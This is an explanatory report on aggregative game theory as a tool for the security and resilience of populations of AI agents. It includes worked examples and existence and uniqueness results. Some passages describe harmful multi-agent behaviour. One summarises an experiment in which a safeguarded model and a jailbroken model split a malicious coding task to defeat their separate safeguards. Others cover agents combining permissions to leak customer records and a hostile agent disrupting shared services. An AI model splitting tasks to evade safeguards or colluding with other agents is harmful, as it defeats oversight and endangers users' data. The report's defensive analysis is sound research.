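# Aggregative games and the resilience of multi-agent systems

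## Why populations of AI agents raise a security problem of their own

A multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers whose actions affect one another. They may be people, firms, robots or computer programs, but in this report they are mostly AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a task by running code, browsing the web, sending messages and operating other software, often with no person checking each step. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, has several models of such systems. In one, the aggregative game, each participant's result depends only on its own action and on a summary of what everybody does, such as a total or an average. It is an open question whether such a coarse description can help keep a large population of AI agents working under faults and attacks.

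The question has become practical because AI agents increasingly interact with one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that groups of advanced agents were still rare, though some already traded assets or recommended actions to military commanders. They also noted that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, even though they would soon interact.

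### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does, given everyone's actions.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, use the same online service, and each decides how many requests to send per minute. The service slows down as the number of requests grows, so each request is worth 100 minus the total sent by both agents. An agent that sends x requests when the total is X therefore earns x × (100 − X). For simplicity, each agent can send either 25 or 35 requests.

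| | B sends 25 | B sends 35 |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends 25** | A earns 1,250, B earns 1,250 | A earns 1,000, B earns 1,400 |
| **A sends 35** | A earns 1,400, B earns 1,000 | A earns 1,050, B earns 1,050 |

When both send 25, for instance, the total is 50, each request is worth 50, and each agent earns 25 × 50 = 1,250.

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B sends 25, A earns 1,400 by sending 35 and only 1,250 by sending 25. If B sends 35, A earns 1,050 by sending 35 and 1,000 by sending 25. So 35 is A's best response in either case, and also B's, since the agents are alike. The pair (35, 35) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own action.

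An equilibrium in this sense need not be a good outcome. Both agents would earn 200 more if both sent 25, but neither has a reason to cut back alone. The definition also considers only changes that one agent makes for its own benefit. This matters for security because it leaves out two agents that agree to change their actions together, and an agent that accepts a loss to hurt someone else.

### Threats that arise from interaction

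Multi-agent security is the study of threats that arise or grow when AI agents interact, and of defences against them. Agents may interact directly, for example by sending each other messages, or through something they share, such as a market, a memory store or the service in the example. These interactions can also involve people and institutions.

Hammond and colleagues treat multi-agent security as one of seven risk factors that can lead to three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although they should compete, as sellers in a market should. The security risks they list include coordinated attacks by swarms of agents and breaches that cascade from one agent to the next. They argue that work on single agents will not necessarily remove such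 risks. Agents that serve their owners faithfully can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge, and an error rate tolerable in one agent may compound across a network.

These examples illustrate a more general claim, that security is non-compositional. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever all of its parts have it. The claim is therefore that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system.

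Suppose a company's rules forbid customer records to leave its network. One of its agents can read the records but has no channel to the outside, and another can send e-mail to anyone but cannot read the records. Each agent correctly passes its own safety test. But if the two can exchange messages, the first can pass records to the second, which can e-mail them outside the network. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest formal version of this situation: two capabilities and a single rule under which they together yield a third, forbidden one. A team whose agents each hold one of the two capabilities can therefore reach the forbidden one, even though no agent could do so alone.

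Spera concedes that the counterexample is not new mathematics and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The contribution is the consequence for AI products, where a developer who checks components separately and then connects them has no formal guarantee about the whole. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods, also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step with several joint prerequisites. That figure shows that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but not how often they lead to harm.

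In 2024, Jones and colleagues had two models work together to write code with security vulnerabilities. One was Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model with strict safeguards, and the other was Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Claude did the difficult subtasks that looked innocent, and Llama did the easy ones that were plainly malicious. Each model alone succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts, while the combination succeeded in 43%. Both models are now old, but the result is evidence that a combination of models can defeat separate safeguards. It provides little evidence about whether agents would team up of their own accord, because the experimenters played the adversary and divided up the work.

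Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give two reasons to doubt that rigorously proving each agent safe would solve the problem. First, a single agent might run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do damage requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this for every program. With limits on memory, the size of the numbers involved and running time, the question becomes answerable in principle, but the work required can grow beyond any practical bound. Second, agents that have been proved safe individually can behave unsafely together. These are worst-case results about methods that must work for every possible agent. They don't rule out proofs about agents of a deliberately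 restricted design, and Franco and Gershenson also discuss weaker notions of safety for practical use.

A position paper, *Position* (2026), goes further and argues that a system's safety depends more on how its models interact than on the quality of the individual models. It reports, among other failures, that outputs change dramatically with the order in which models deliberate, and that early judgments spread through a group whether or not they are correct. It also argues that mechanism design, the branch of game theory that tries to set rules and incentives so that self-interested players produce a desired result, merely exchanges one pathology for another. That is a strong claim to base on three failure modes, but it directly challenges any attempt to secure agents by shaping their payoffs.

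In the records example and the experiment with two models, harm comes from combining different abilities, but it can also come from accumulation alone. In the shared service, a tester might allow each agent 20 requests and test the agents in pairs. The total is then 40, each request is worth 60, and every pair looks healthy. If nine such agents share the service, the total is 180 and each request is worth −80, because the delay outweighs the value of the answer. Every agent loses 1,600, even though none has gained a new ability or done anything it did not do in the test.

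### Security, robustness and resilience

Security, robustness and resilience are different properties, and a system can have one without the others, though writers on this subject often use the terms interchangeably.

Security means keeping an attacker from a goal, such as reading customer records. Robustness means that a system's behaviour changes little under a disturbance. Resilience is how well a system keeps functioning under faults or attacks and how well it recovers. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) similarly associates security with prevention and protection, and resilience with continuity and recovery. It assumes that some breaches will succeed whatever the defender does. A resilient system prepares before an incident, for example through redundancy. During the incident it contains the damage and keeps essential functions going, and afterwards its operators use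 what happened to improve it. On this view, a defender can succeed without stopping every attack, by limiting the attacker's impact and recovering quickly. Time, computing power and human attention are finite, so whatever is used for prevention is not available for recovery, and how to balance the two is a question for formal analysis.

Resilience also covers failures that occur without an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent stability" for resilience against failures caused by interaction between agents, such as feedback loops and cascades. It advises organisations that deploy agents to test for such behaviour even when each agent has passed an individual safety evaluation.

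Resilience means little until somebody names the quantity that the system is supposed to keep. For example, suppose the shared service now has nine agents that may send any number of requests, and each sends 10, for a total of 90. This is a Nash equilibrium, because when the other eight agents send 80 requests in total, the ninth earns x × (20 − x) from sending x requests, and this is largest at x = 10. Each request is then worth 10, so each agent earns 100.

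Now suppose one agent turns hostile, meaning it acts to harm the others or to exploit them outside the rules that the model assumes. It doubles its requests to 20, and the eight honest agents, which follow their own stated payoffs and report truthfully, have not yet reacted. The total rises from 90 to 100, so each request is now worth nothing and the honest agents' payoffs fall from 100 to zero. An operator who watches only the total load sees an increase of about 11% and may well call the system robust.

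The hostile agent's payoff has fallen to zero as well. An agent that cared only about its payoff would never have made the change, but the equilibrium offered no protection against an agent with other goals. A faulty agent that sends 20 requests because of a programming error would do the same damage in that minute. The difference between the two matters later, because an attacker can watch the defence and adapt to it.

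Neither of those numbers measures how quickly the system recovers. If the hostile agent returns to 10 requests after a minute and the honest agents have not changed theirs, every payoff returns to 100 immediately. Recovery may take many rounds if the honest agents have changed their requests in response, and whether it happens at all depends on how they adjust. Anyone claiming resilience should therefore specify whether the claim concerns the total load, the honest agents' payoffs or the time to recovery, and how large a disturbance it allows for. Even then, the claim may not cover security in the strict sense, because a thief who copies records through the service without adding to the traffic changes none of these quantities.

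### Why the analysis outgrows pairs of agents

The table for two agents with two actions each contained eight numbers, two payoffs for each of the four combinations of actions. With n agents and m actions per agent, there are m<sup>n</sup> combinations, and each needs one payoff per agent, so the full table takes n × m<sup>n</sup> numbers. Ten agents with two actions each need 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 numbers, twenty need almost 21 million, and thirty need more than 32 billion. The total also grows with the number of actions, so ten agents with ten actions each need 100 billion.

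Analysing agents two at a time avoids this growth. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, and with two actions per agent, each pair needs a table of eight numbers, for a total of 360. However, pairwise analysis misses problems that arise only in larger groups. The agents with 20 requests each passed every pairwise test and still overloaded the service as a group of nine. Likewise, if a forbidden result requires three capabilities and three agents hold one each, testing them in pairs will not reveal the danger. Testing every possible group would catch both problems, but ten agents form 1,023 groups (counting single agents), and thirty form more than a billion. In Spera's framework, a computer can quickly list everything a given group can reach, but only if somebody has already written down all the rules by which capabilities combine. For a changing population of agents with different owners, it is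 hard to see who could supply those rules.

The shared service doesn't need such a table, because its formula uses only an agent's own requests and the total. The proposal to build multi-agent security on aggregative games generalises from cases like this one to the idea that a summary of the population's behaviour may be enough to predict how each agent will act and how far a few bad agents can disturb the rest. If so, an analyst could study a very large population using one payoff formula per type of agent and a short list of numbers, without tracking every combination of individual actions.

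## What makes a game aggregative

The shared service is an aggregative game because each payoff depends only on the agent's own requests and the total. Cornes and Hartley (2005), in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, define such games as follows. Each of n players chooses a number at the same time as the others. Player i's action is x<sub>i</sub>, which lies between zero and some upper limit, and X is the sum of all n actions. Player i's payoff, π<sub>i</sub>, could in principle depend on every single action. The game is aggregative if each player i has a function v<sub>i</sub> with only two inputs such that

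π<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = v<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, X)

for every combination of actions. The sum X is the aggregate. An average works equally well if the number of players is fixed. The function has the subscript i because players may differ. If one agent valued each request at 150 − X and the others at 100 − X, the game would still be aggregative.

A game is aggregative if any player who keeps the same action gets the same payoff however the others' actions are rearranged, as long as their total doesn't change. In the shared service with nine agents, an agent that sends 10 requests earns 100 whether the other eight send 10 each or one of them sends 80 and the rest send nothing.

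Every two-player game in which the actions are numbers is aggregative. It passes the test because the only other player cannot change its action without changing the total. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), which studies players who copy successful opponents, notes that the property may seem less compelling with two players. The definition starts to exclude games only when there are three or more players.

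### Where the idea comes from

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed an aggregative game in 1838. Reinhard Selten defined the class in 1970, in a German-language monograph on how firms with several products set prices. He called the games *aggregierbar* and was the first to see that their structure makes equilibria easier to compute.

In 1980 Pradeep Dubey, Andreu Mas-Colell and Martin Shubik made the same property an axiom for models of trade. Under their aggregation axiom, what a trader obtains depends on the trader's own message to the market and on the sum of all messages. They thought this reflected how supply and demand work in organised markets. They found that with finitely many traders the equilibria are almost always inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one trader better off and none worse off.

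Luis Corchón's 1994 paper listed many familiar economic models that are aggregative games. It also established the English name "aggregative game", although Cornes and Hartley credit the name itself to Selten.

### The shared service and two other examples

The shared service, in which agent i's payoff is x<sub>i</sub> × (100 − X), has the same form as Cournot's model of competition. In Cournot's model, several firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price falls as their total output rises. If the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing, a firm's profit is its output times (100 − X), the same formula with output in place of requests and price in place of value per request. More generally, the price can be any function f(X) of total output, and each firm can have its own costs c<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>). The profit x<sub>i</sub>f(X) − c<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)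 still depends only on the firm's own output and the total. The models differ in that a market price normally doesn't fall below zero, whereas a request can have negative value because an agent loses time waiting for an answer.

In a public-goods game, each player contributes individually to something that benefits all of them. Suppose the nine agents maintain a shared list of malicious websites. Agent i contributes g<sub>i</sub> hours, and G is the total. The agents find the most dangerous sites first, so each additional hour adds less benefit. The benefit to each agent is 12G − G²/2 for totals up to 12, and each hour reduces the contributor's payoff by 2. Agent i's payoff is then 12G − G²/2 − 2g<sub>i</sub>, and the aggregate is G.

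In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, and the payoff from a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose each of the nine agents connects to server A or server B and suffers a delay that grows with the number of agents on its server. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the sum X is the number of agents on A and 9 − X is the number on B, so X gives both loads. With three servers, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the sum is not enough, because two agents on server 1 produce the same sum as one agent on server 0 and one on server 2. The aggregate then has to be a list of loads, which the simple definition doesn't allow.

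### Wider definitions

Researchers have relaxed the definition in several directions, and each extension admits more games at some price.

The mildest change to the definition replaces the sum with another function of everyone's actions. Suppose an agent's requests also slow each other down, so that x requests put a load of x² on the service. The total load L is the sum of these squares, and agent i's payoff is x<sub>i</sub> × (100 − L). A change of units makes this game fit the original definition. If each agent chooses its load y<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>² instead of its number of requests, the payoff becomes √y<sub>i</sub> × (100 − Y), where Y is the plain sum of the loads. In *Fully Aggregative Games*, Cornes and Hartley (2009) prove more generally that a game is strategically equivalent to one with a simple sum if each player's payoff and marginal payoff (the gain from a slightly higher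 action) depend only on the player's own action and on one function that is common to all players. With almost no added difficulty, this extension brings in, for example, contests in which twice the effort does not have twice the effect.

The condition on marginal payoffs is essential, though. Suppose the load on the service were x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> + … + x<sub>9</sub>. One more request from agent 1 would raise the load by x<sub>2</sub>. Even if agent 1's payoff depended only on its own requests and the load, it would have to know what agent 2 was doing to work out its marginal payoff.

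In 2010 the economist Martin Jensen let each player have a different aggregate. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) uses the resulting division into three classes. Linearly aggregative games use a plain sum, generalised aggregative games use another common function, and quasi-aggregative games use a function that varies from player to player. In a quasi-aggregative version of the service, nearby traffic might slow an agent more than distant traffic, so each agent would face its own weighted total of the others' requests. This is more realistic for agents in different places, but the operator then needs nine load figures instead of one to describe the state of the system. Calculating them requires up to 72 weights, one for the effect of each agent on each of the other eight.

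In another extension, the aggregate is still common to all players but is a list of d numbers. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) requires each number to be a sum with one term per player, but lets payoffs depend on the numbers in any non-linear way. In its investment game example, each number is the imbalance between buyers and sellers of one stock, and these imbalances determine the prices. The three-server game also fits, with one number for each server. *Multiple-aggregate Games* (Dickson, 2017) uses several aggregates for players in groups, where members contribute to their own group's action and are affected by other groups' actions.

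This extension requires more computation. The running time of Cummings and colleagues' algorithm for finding an approximate equilibrium grows moderately with the number of players but exponentially with d. For example, a search that tries ten values for each number in the list would have to check ten cases if d = 1 and a million if d = 6.

### Aggregates over a network

In some games, agents respond only to their neighbours. *Network Aggregative Games and Distributed Mean Field Control via Consensus Theory* (Parise, Grammatico and colleagues, 2015) studies games in which each agent's cost depends on its own action and a weighted average of its neighbours' actions. A companion paper, *Network aggregative games*, describes these games as quasi-aggregative because agents with different neighbours have different averages.

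One application of aggregative games models opinions as numbers from 0 to 1. An agent wants to be close to both its initial opinion and its neighbours' average opinion, and a stubbornness parameter sets the balance. If the initial opinion is 0.2, the neighbours' average is 0.8 and the agent weights the two equally, its best choice is 0.5.

The network adds information about who can affect whom. Suppose the nine agents stand in a ring and each responds only to the agents on either side. If agent 5 doubles its activity, only agents 4 and 6 have reason to react at first, and the change reaches agent 1 later, if at all. In the shared service, the change affects every agent immediately. But with a network, the analyst must know who is connected to whom. The network's shape also affects whether the agents' activity settles as they respond to one another.

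In some other aggregative games, the network determines what players know but has no influence on who can harm whom. In *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* (Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag, 2016), each player's payoff depends on the actions of the whole population, but a player can communicate only with its neighbours. Each player keeps an estimate of the aggregate and improves it by exchanging information with them. Cutting a link to a hostile agent can shield its neighbours in a game of the kind that Parise and colleagues describe. In Koshal and colleagues' setting, the hostile agent still adds to everybody's total, and the others have one fewer source of information about that total. The two problems can share methods, however. *Distributed convergence to Nash equilibria in network and average aggregative games* (Parise, Grammatico and colleagues, 2020) shows that its algorithm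 for games among neighbours can also find an equilibrium without a central coordinator when everybody responds to the average of the whole population.

### Borders with other classes of games

Several better-known classes overlap with aggregative games, and it is easy to credit one class with results that hold only for another.

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many players choose each action, but not on who they are. The shared service is anonymous, as is every game with a simple sum in which all players have the same actions available, because the counts for each action determine the total. But an anonymous game may not be aggregative in the simple sense. Suppose the operator cuts off whichever agent sends the most requests. An agent that sends 20 loses access if the other eight send 10 each, but keeps it if one of them sends 80 and the others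 send none, even though the total is 100 in both cases. This game becomes aggregative if the aggregate is a list with one count for each possible action, which is why Cummings and colleagues can treat anonymous games as a special case of their aggregative games.

They also treat weighted congestion games, in which some players add more load to a resource than others, as a special case. Under the simple definition, a congestion game in which players choose between two servers is aggregative, but one with three servers is not.

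A potential game has a single function P of all actions that tracks everybody's incentives. Whenever one player changes its action alone, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The shared service is a potential game, with

P = 100X − (sum of all x<sub>i</sub>²) − (sum of x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub> over all pairs of agents).

When one of nine agents goes from 10 requests to 20, its payoff falls from 100 to 0. P also falls by 100, because its first term rises by 1,000 while the squares subtract 300 more and the products with the other eight agents subtract 800 more.

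This depends on the formula being linear. Cornes and Hartley point out that Cournot competition is aggregative whatever the relation between output and price, but is a potential game only if that relation is linear. An exact potential requires the effect of j's action on i's marginal payoff to equal the effect of i's action on j's. In the shared service, both effects are −1. If each request is instead worth 100 − X²/100, delay builds up slowly at first and then quickly. When agent i sends 10 requests, agent j sends 20 and the total is 90, the effects are −2 on i and −2.2 on j. The game is still aggregative, but it has no exact potential. Every unweighted congestion game has one, so this version of the service is not an unweighted congestion game either.

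A mean-field game has infinitely many players, each of whom is negligible and responds only to the statistical distribution of the others, often as it changes over time. If the service had infinitely many negligible agents, each affected by the average number of requests, it would be both an aggregative game and a mean-field game. With nine agents it is only aggregative, because each agent sends a ninth of the traffic at equilibrium and accounts for its own effect on the delay.

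### Strategic substitutes and complements

Two aggregative games with the same aggregate can behave in opposite ways, depending on how players react when the others do more. Actions are strategic substitutes if a player's best response is to do less, and strategic complements if it is to do more.

In the shared service, requests are strategic substitutes. If the other eight agents send 80 requests in total, the ninth does best by sending 10. If they send 90, it does best by sending 5. The opinions in the network example are strategic complements. When the neighbours' average rises from 0.8 to 1, the agent's best choice rises from 0.5 to 0.6. So if a disturbance makes one agent in the service send more requests, the others cut back and offset some of the increase, whereas in the opinion example the others move in the same direction as the disturbance.

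Whether the others' actions help or hurt a player is separate from whether they lead it to do more or less. In the service, extra requests from others lower an agent's payoff and cause it to send fewer. In the public-goods game, extra work by others also causes an agent to do less, but raises its payoff. If the other eight contribute a total of 6 hours to the list of malicious sites, the ninth does best by adding 4, for a payoff of 62. If they contribute 8, it does best by adding 2, for a payoff of 66.

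Some games fit neither description, and a theory that covered only substitutes or only complements would miss them. Suppose agents bid for a task worth 100, each pays its bid whether or not it wins, and its chance of winning is its share of all bids. An agent that bids x<sub>i</sub> when all bids total X has an expected payoff of 100x<sub>i</sub>/X − x<sub>i</sub>. Its best bid is 16 if the others bid 4 in total, 25 if they bid 25, and 16 again if they bid 64. Cornes and Hartley note that best responses rise and then fall in this way in contests, in some Cournot markets and in the use of resources open to everyone.

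### Two hard cases for the definition

Everything so far assumes that it doesn't matter who contributes to the aggregate, or that it matters only through a fixed weight. Real systems often have agents with special powers. If agent 1's requests are three times as heavy as anyone else's, a weighted sum accounts for this. But suppose agent 1 has administrator's rights, and one of its commands locks the service for everybody. If agents 1 and 2 swap actions, the outcome changes even though the total stays the same. The natural fix is to add a second number to the aggregate that records whether agent 1 has issued the command. This adds little to the aggregate when there is one administrator, or a few types of agent with different powers.

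An aggregate works badly when the danger lies in particular combinations. In the company described earlier, one agent could read customer records and another could send e-mail outside the company. A message from the reader to the sender may leak the records, while a message between two other agents is harmless, yet each adds one to a count of all messages. With nine agents, there are 72 possible pairs of a sender and a receiver. If any of these pairs might be dangerous and nobody knows which, the aggregate needs 72 numbers, one for each pair.

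*Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) at first allows the aggregate to be any function of all the actions, before it turns to sums. Taken literally, the broader definition makes every game aggregative, because the aggregate could be the complete list of what everybody did.

Stricter rules about the form of the aggregate do less to prevent this than one might expect. *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables* (2023) shows that a game is aggregative in the multi-dimensional sense whenever its payoffs are continuous and stay the same if other players exchange actions. This class is very broad, but the list of numbers that makes up the aggregate can be long. For eight other agents, a list that always works is the sum of their actions, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on up to the eighth powers. One can recover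 all eight actions from these eight sums, though not who chose which, so the aggregate is no shorter than the list of actions it replaces.

Limiting the aggregate to one number doesn't by itself narrow the definition, because one number can encode every agent's action. Suppose each agent sends a whole number of requests from 0 to 99, and the aggregate is a weighted sum in which agent 1's requests are multiplied by 1, agent 2's by 100, agent 3's by 10,000 and so on. Each agent's requests can be read from the sum, two digits at a time, so any payoff that depends on the agents' requests can be written as a function of it.

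Cummings and colleagues exclude such tricks with two further conditions. The first is bounded influence, which means that no single player can move the aggregate by more than a small amount, and that this amount shrinks as the population grows. The second is that a change in the aggregate never alters a payoff by more than the size of the change. If the 18-digit code is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, agent 9 alone can move it by 0.99, which violates bounded influence. Agent 1 can move it by only about 0.0000000000000001, so under the second condition its requests could have practically no effect on anyone else's payoff. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015), which also gives an algorithm for aggregative games, adds the useful requirement that the number of entries in the aggregate be a fixed constant. The shared service meets this requirement because its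 aggregate is a single total, whether there are nine agents or nine thousand. An aggregate with a separate entry for every ordered pair of agents would not meet it, since nine thousand agents would need almost 81 million entries.

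## When an equilibrium exists, is unique and shifts predictably

To predict a population's behaviour from its aggregate, an analyst needs the game to have an equilibrium, preferably only one, that moves in a known direction when conditions change. The shared service has all three properties, but fairly small changes to it can remove any of them. In this section, "equilibrium" always means a pure equilibrium, in which each player picks a definite action rather than choosing at random.

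### Solving the shared service

If the other eight agents send Y requests in total, the ninth earns x × (100 − Y − x) from sending x. Its marginal payoff is 100 − Y − 2x, which is zero at its best response, x = (100 − Y)/2. If all nine agents send the same number, then Y = 8x, which gives 10x = 100, so each agent sends 10 requests. This is the equilibrium described earlier, with a total X of 90 and a payoff of 100 per agent, or 900 for all nine.

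They could earn far more. Their joint payoff, X × (100 − X), peaks at 2,500 when X = 50. If they split this equally, each agent sends about 5.6 requests and gets a payoff of about 278. But this is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could raise its own payoff to about 772 by sending 27.8 requests.

The equilibrium therefore wastes 1,600 of a possible 2,500, or 64%. When the total is 90, one more request is worth about 10 to its sender, but it also lowers the value of the sender's other 10 requests by 1 each, so the sender gains roughly nothing. The same request lowers the value of the other agents' 80 requests by 1 each, and the sender has no reason to count that loss of 80. (A charge on requests can make it count, as a later section explains.)

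The waste grows with the number of agents. With n agents, each sends 100/(n + 1) requests and together they earn 10,000n/(n + 1)². This total falls from 2,222 with two agents to 99 with ninety-nine.

### One equation instead of nine

The calculation was short because the agents were identical. If they differ, the best responses form nine equations with nine unknowns. The backward reply method reduces them to one equation for any number of agents.

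The method starts from a candidate total X. For each agent, the analyst finds the backward reply, which is the action that would be a best response if the total, including that action, came to X. The candidate is an equilibrium total if the backward replies add up to X.

In the service, an agent's marginal payoff is 100 − X − x, where x is its own action and X is the total, so its backward reply is 100 − X. When X is above 100, the reply is zero. When X is below 50, there is no reply, because a single agent would have to send more than the total.

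| Candidate total | Each agent's backward reply | Sum of nine replies |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 180 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 95 | 5 | 45 |

The agents' replies add up to the total X only when X = 90, the solution of 9 × (100 − X) = X. The calculation is only slightly longer when agents differ. If agent 1 values each request at 110 − X, its reply is 110 − X, and the equation becomes 110 − X + 8 × (100 − X) = X. The solution is X = 91, with 19 requests from agent 1 and 9 from each of the others.

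Selten used this method in 1970. According to *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013), he proved that a player has at most one reply to each total if the slope of the player's best response is greater than −1. In the service the slope is −1/2, since an agent cuts its requests by half of whatever the others add. The method requires an aggregate that is common to all players and that a change of units can turn into a plain sum, so it does not apply to most network games, where each agent responds to its own neighbours.

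Cornes and Hartley divide each reply by the total to get the player's share. The shares add up to 1 at an equilibrium, so if every player's share falls as the total rises, only one total can be an equilibrium. Their version also works for games that have neither strategic substitutes nor strategic complements, such as the game in which agents bid for a task worth 100 and pay whether or not they win. There the backward reply is X − X²/100, which rises until X reaches 50 and then falls, but the share is 1 − X/100, which always falls. For nine agents, 9 × (1 − X/100) = 1, so the bids total about 88.9 and each agent has an expected payoff of only 1.2.

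### Existence without well-behaved payoffs

The standard existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium under three conditions. Each player's possible actions must form a bounded range that has no gaps and includes its end points. Payoffs must be continuous. Each payoff must also be concave in the player's own action, which means that each additional unit adds no more to the payoff than the previous one. *Who Matters to Whom* (2026), which studies peer influence in networks, shows that the theorem holds for a wide range of aggregates, including smooth approximations to the highest action among an agent's peers. The shared service meets all three conditions as long as requests have an upper limit.

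Concavity is easy to lose, however. Suppose an agent must open a session before it can send anything, and doing so lowers its payoff by 150. Sending one request can then be worse than sending none, even when sending 20 would be better than sending none. As the others' traffic grows, the agent's best response shrinks at first and then drops abruptly to zero.

Novshek (1985), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, proved that an equilibrium can exist despite such jumps. His theorem about firms in Cournot's model allows start-up costs, economies of scale and differences between firms. Its one substantial condition is that a firm's marginal revenue declines as the other firms produce more. In the service, the counterpart of marginal revenue is 100 − Y − 2x, which falls as Y rises, so the condition holds.

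The proof uses backward replies. In the working-paper version, Novshek (1984) starts from a total so high that every reply is zero and then lowers it. With the session fee, an agent that sends 100 − X requests earns (100 − X)² − 150, so taking part first becomes profitable when the total has fallen to about 87.8. Staying out is also a valid reply at that total, because an agent that stayed out would have to add its requests to the 87.8 already sent by others. Novshek's procedure then switches agents from zero to the positive reply while the sum of replies doesn't exceed the candidate total. Seven agents with 12.2 requests each make 85.7, and an eighth would push the sum above the total. When the total is lowered to 87.5, the positive reply rises to 12.5 and seven of them sum exactly to the total. This is an equilibrium in which seven agents send 12.5 requests each and two stay out.

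In general, some replies may grow as the total grows, and the sum of the replies can then stay below the falling total. Novshek then raises the total again, letting one firm follow its growing reply while the others keep to the paths already chosen. The sum must cross the total on the way up.

A second way to prove that an equilibrium exists uses a weaker kind of potential. An exact potential, as described earlier, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player moves. For a best-response potential P, it is enough that when a player chooses the action that maximises P, given what the others do, that action is also the player's best response. Any combination of actions that maximises P is then an equilibrium, because no player could raise P by moving alone.

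Such a function is easy to build if every best response falls steadily as the others do more. Let y<sub>i</sub>(z) be the total from the others to which z is agent i's best response, and let

P = (sum over all agents of the area under y<sub>i</sub> from 0 to x<sub>i</sub>) − (sum of x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub> over all pairs of agents).

If agent i increases its action slightly, P changes at the rate y<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) minus the others' total. This rate is positive when the agent is below its best response and negative when it is above it, so P peaks at the best response. In the shared service, y<sub>i</sub>(z) = 100 − 2z, and the formula gives the same potential as in the previous section. The formula also works when each request is worth 100 − X²/100, a version that has no exact potential. The equilibrium in that version is about 10.05 requests per agent.

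In 2006 Pradeep Dubey, Ori Haimanko and Andriy Zapechelnyuk used a still weaker version, the pseudo-potential, to prove existence for aggregative games with strategic substitutes or complements. Jensen's *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials* (2010) extended the approach to quasi-aggregative games, including those where payoffs depend on a mix of the average and the variance of everyone's actions. Neither result needs concave payoffs. With additional assumptions, a potential also ensures that agents reach an equilibrium by repeatedly switching to best responses. However, a potential does not measure efficiency. In the shared service, P is 4,500 at the equilibrium but about 3,611 at the equal split that maximises the joint payoff.

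Without a condition such as Novshek's, an aggregative game may have no equilibrium. Novshek gives an example with two firms, whose costs per unit are about 1.10 and 0.95. The price falls quickly at low output, stays just above 1 over a long range, and then collapses. If the high-cost firm produces nothing, the low-cost firm does best by producing about 0.52 units and selling them at a high price. The high-cost firm then gains by producing about 0.19 units. This makes selling at a high price less profitable for the low-cost firm, which now does better by selling about 5.1 units at a price of about 1. The high-cost firm can't cover its costs at that price, so it stops producing and the cycle repeats. No pair of outputs is stable, because one firm's entry can increase the other's marginal revenue.

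In a simpler case, an honest agent and a hostile agent each choose server A or server B. The honest agent wants a server to itself, and the hostile agent wants to share the honest agent's server so that it can observe the traffic. One of them always gains by moving: the honest agent if they are on the same server, and the hostile agent if they are not. The game is aggregative, like every two-player game with numbers as actions, but neither existence result for potentials applies, because the actions are substitutes for the honest agent and complements for the hostile agent. If both agents choose a server at random with equal probability, neither can gain by changing, but an analyst can then predict only how often they will meet.

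### When there is only one equilibrium

Games whose aggregate is not a single sum need another test for uniqueness. The usual one rewrites the equilibrium as the solution to a variational inequality. Let F<sub>i</sub> be agent i's marginal payoff with its sign reversed. In the shared service, F<sub>i</sub>(x) = x<sub>i</sub> + X − 100. A set of actions x* solves the variational inequality if

sum over i of F<sub>i</sub>(x*) × (y<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ 0

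for every permitted set of actions y. This means that no agent can initially gain by moving in any permitted direction. If payoffs are concave, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. At the service's equilibrium every F<sub>i</sub> is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0, so the condition holds. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) uses a generalised form for cost functions with kinks, where the marginal cost is not a single number, and for games that also limit the total.

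There can be only one solution if F is strongly monotone, that is, if there is a number μ > 0 such that

sum over i of (F<sub>i</sub>(x) − F<sub>i</sub>(y)) × (x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>) ≥ μ × (sum over i of (x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²)

for all permitted x and y. To check this for the service, write d<sub>i</sub> for x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub> and D for the sum of these differences. Then F<sub>i</sub> changes by d<sub>i</sub> + D, and the left-hand side is the sum of all d<sub>i</sub>² plus D². This is never less than the sum of the d<sub>i</sub>², so the condition holds with μ = 1.

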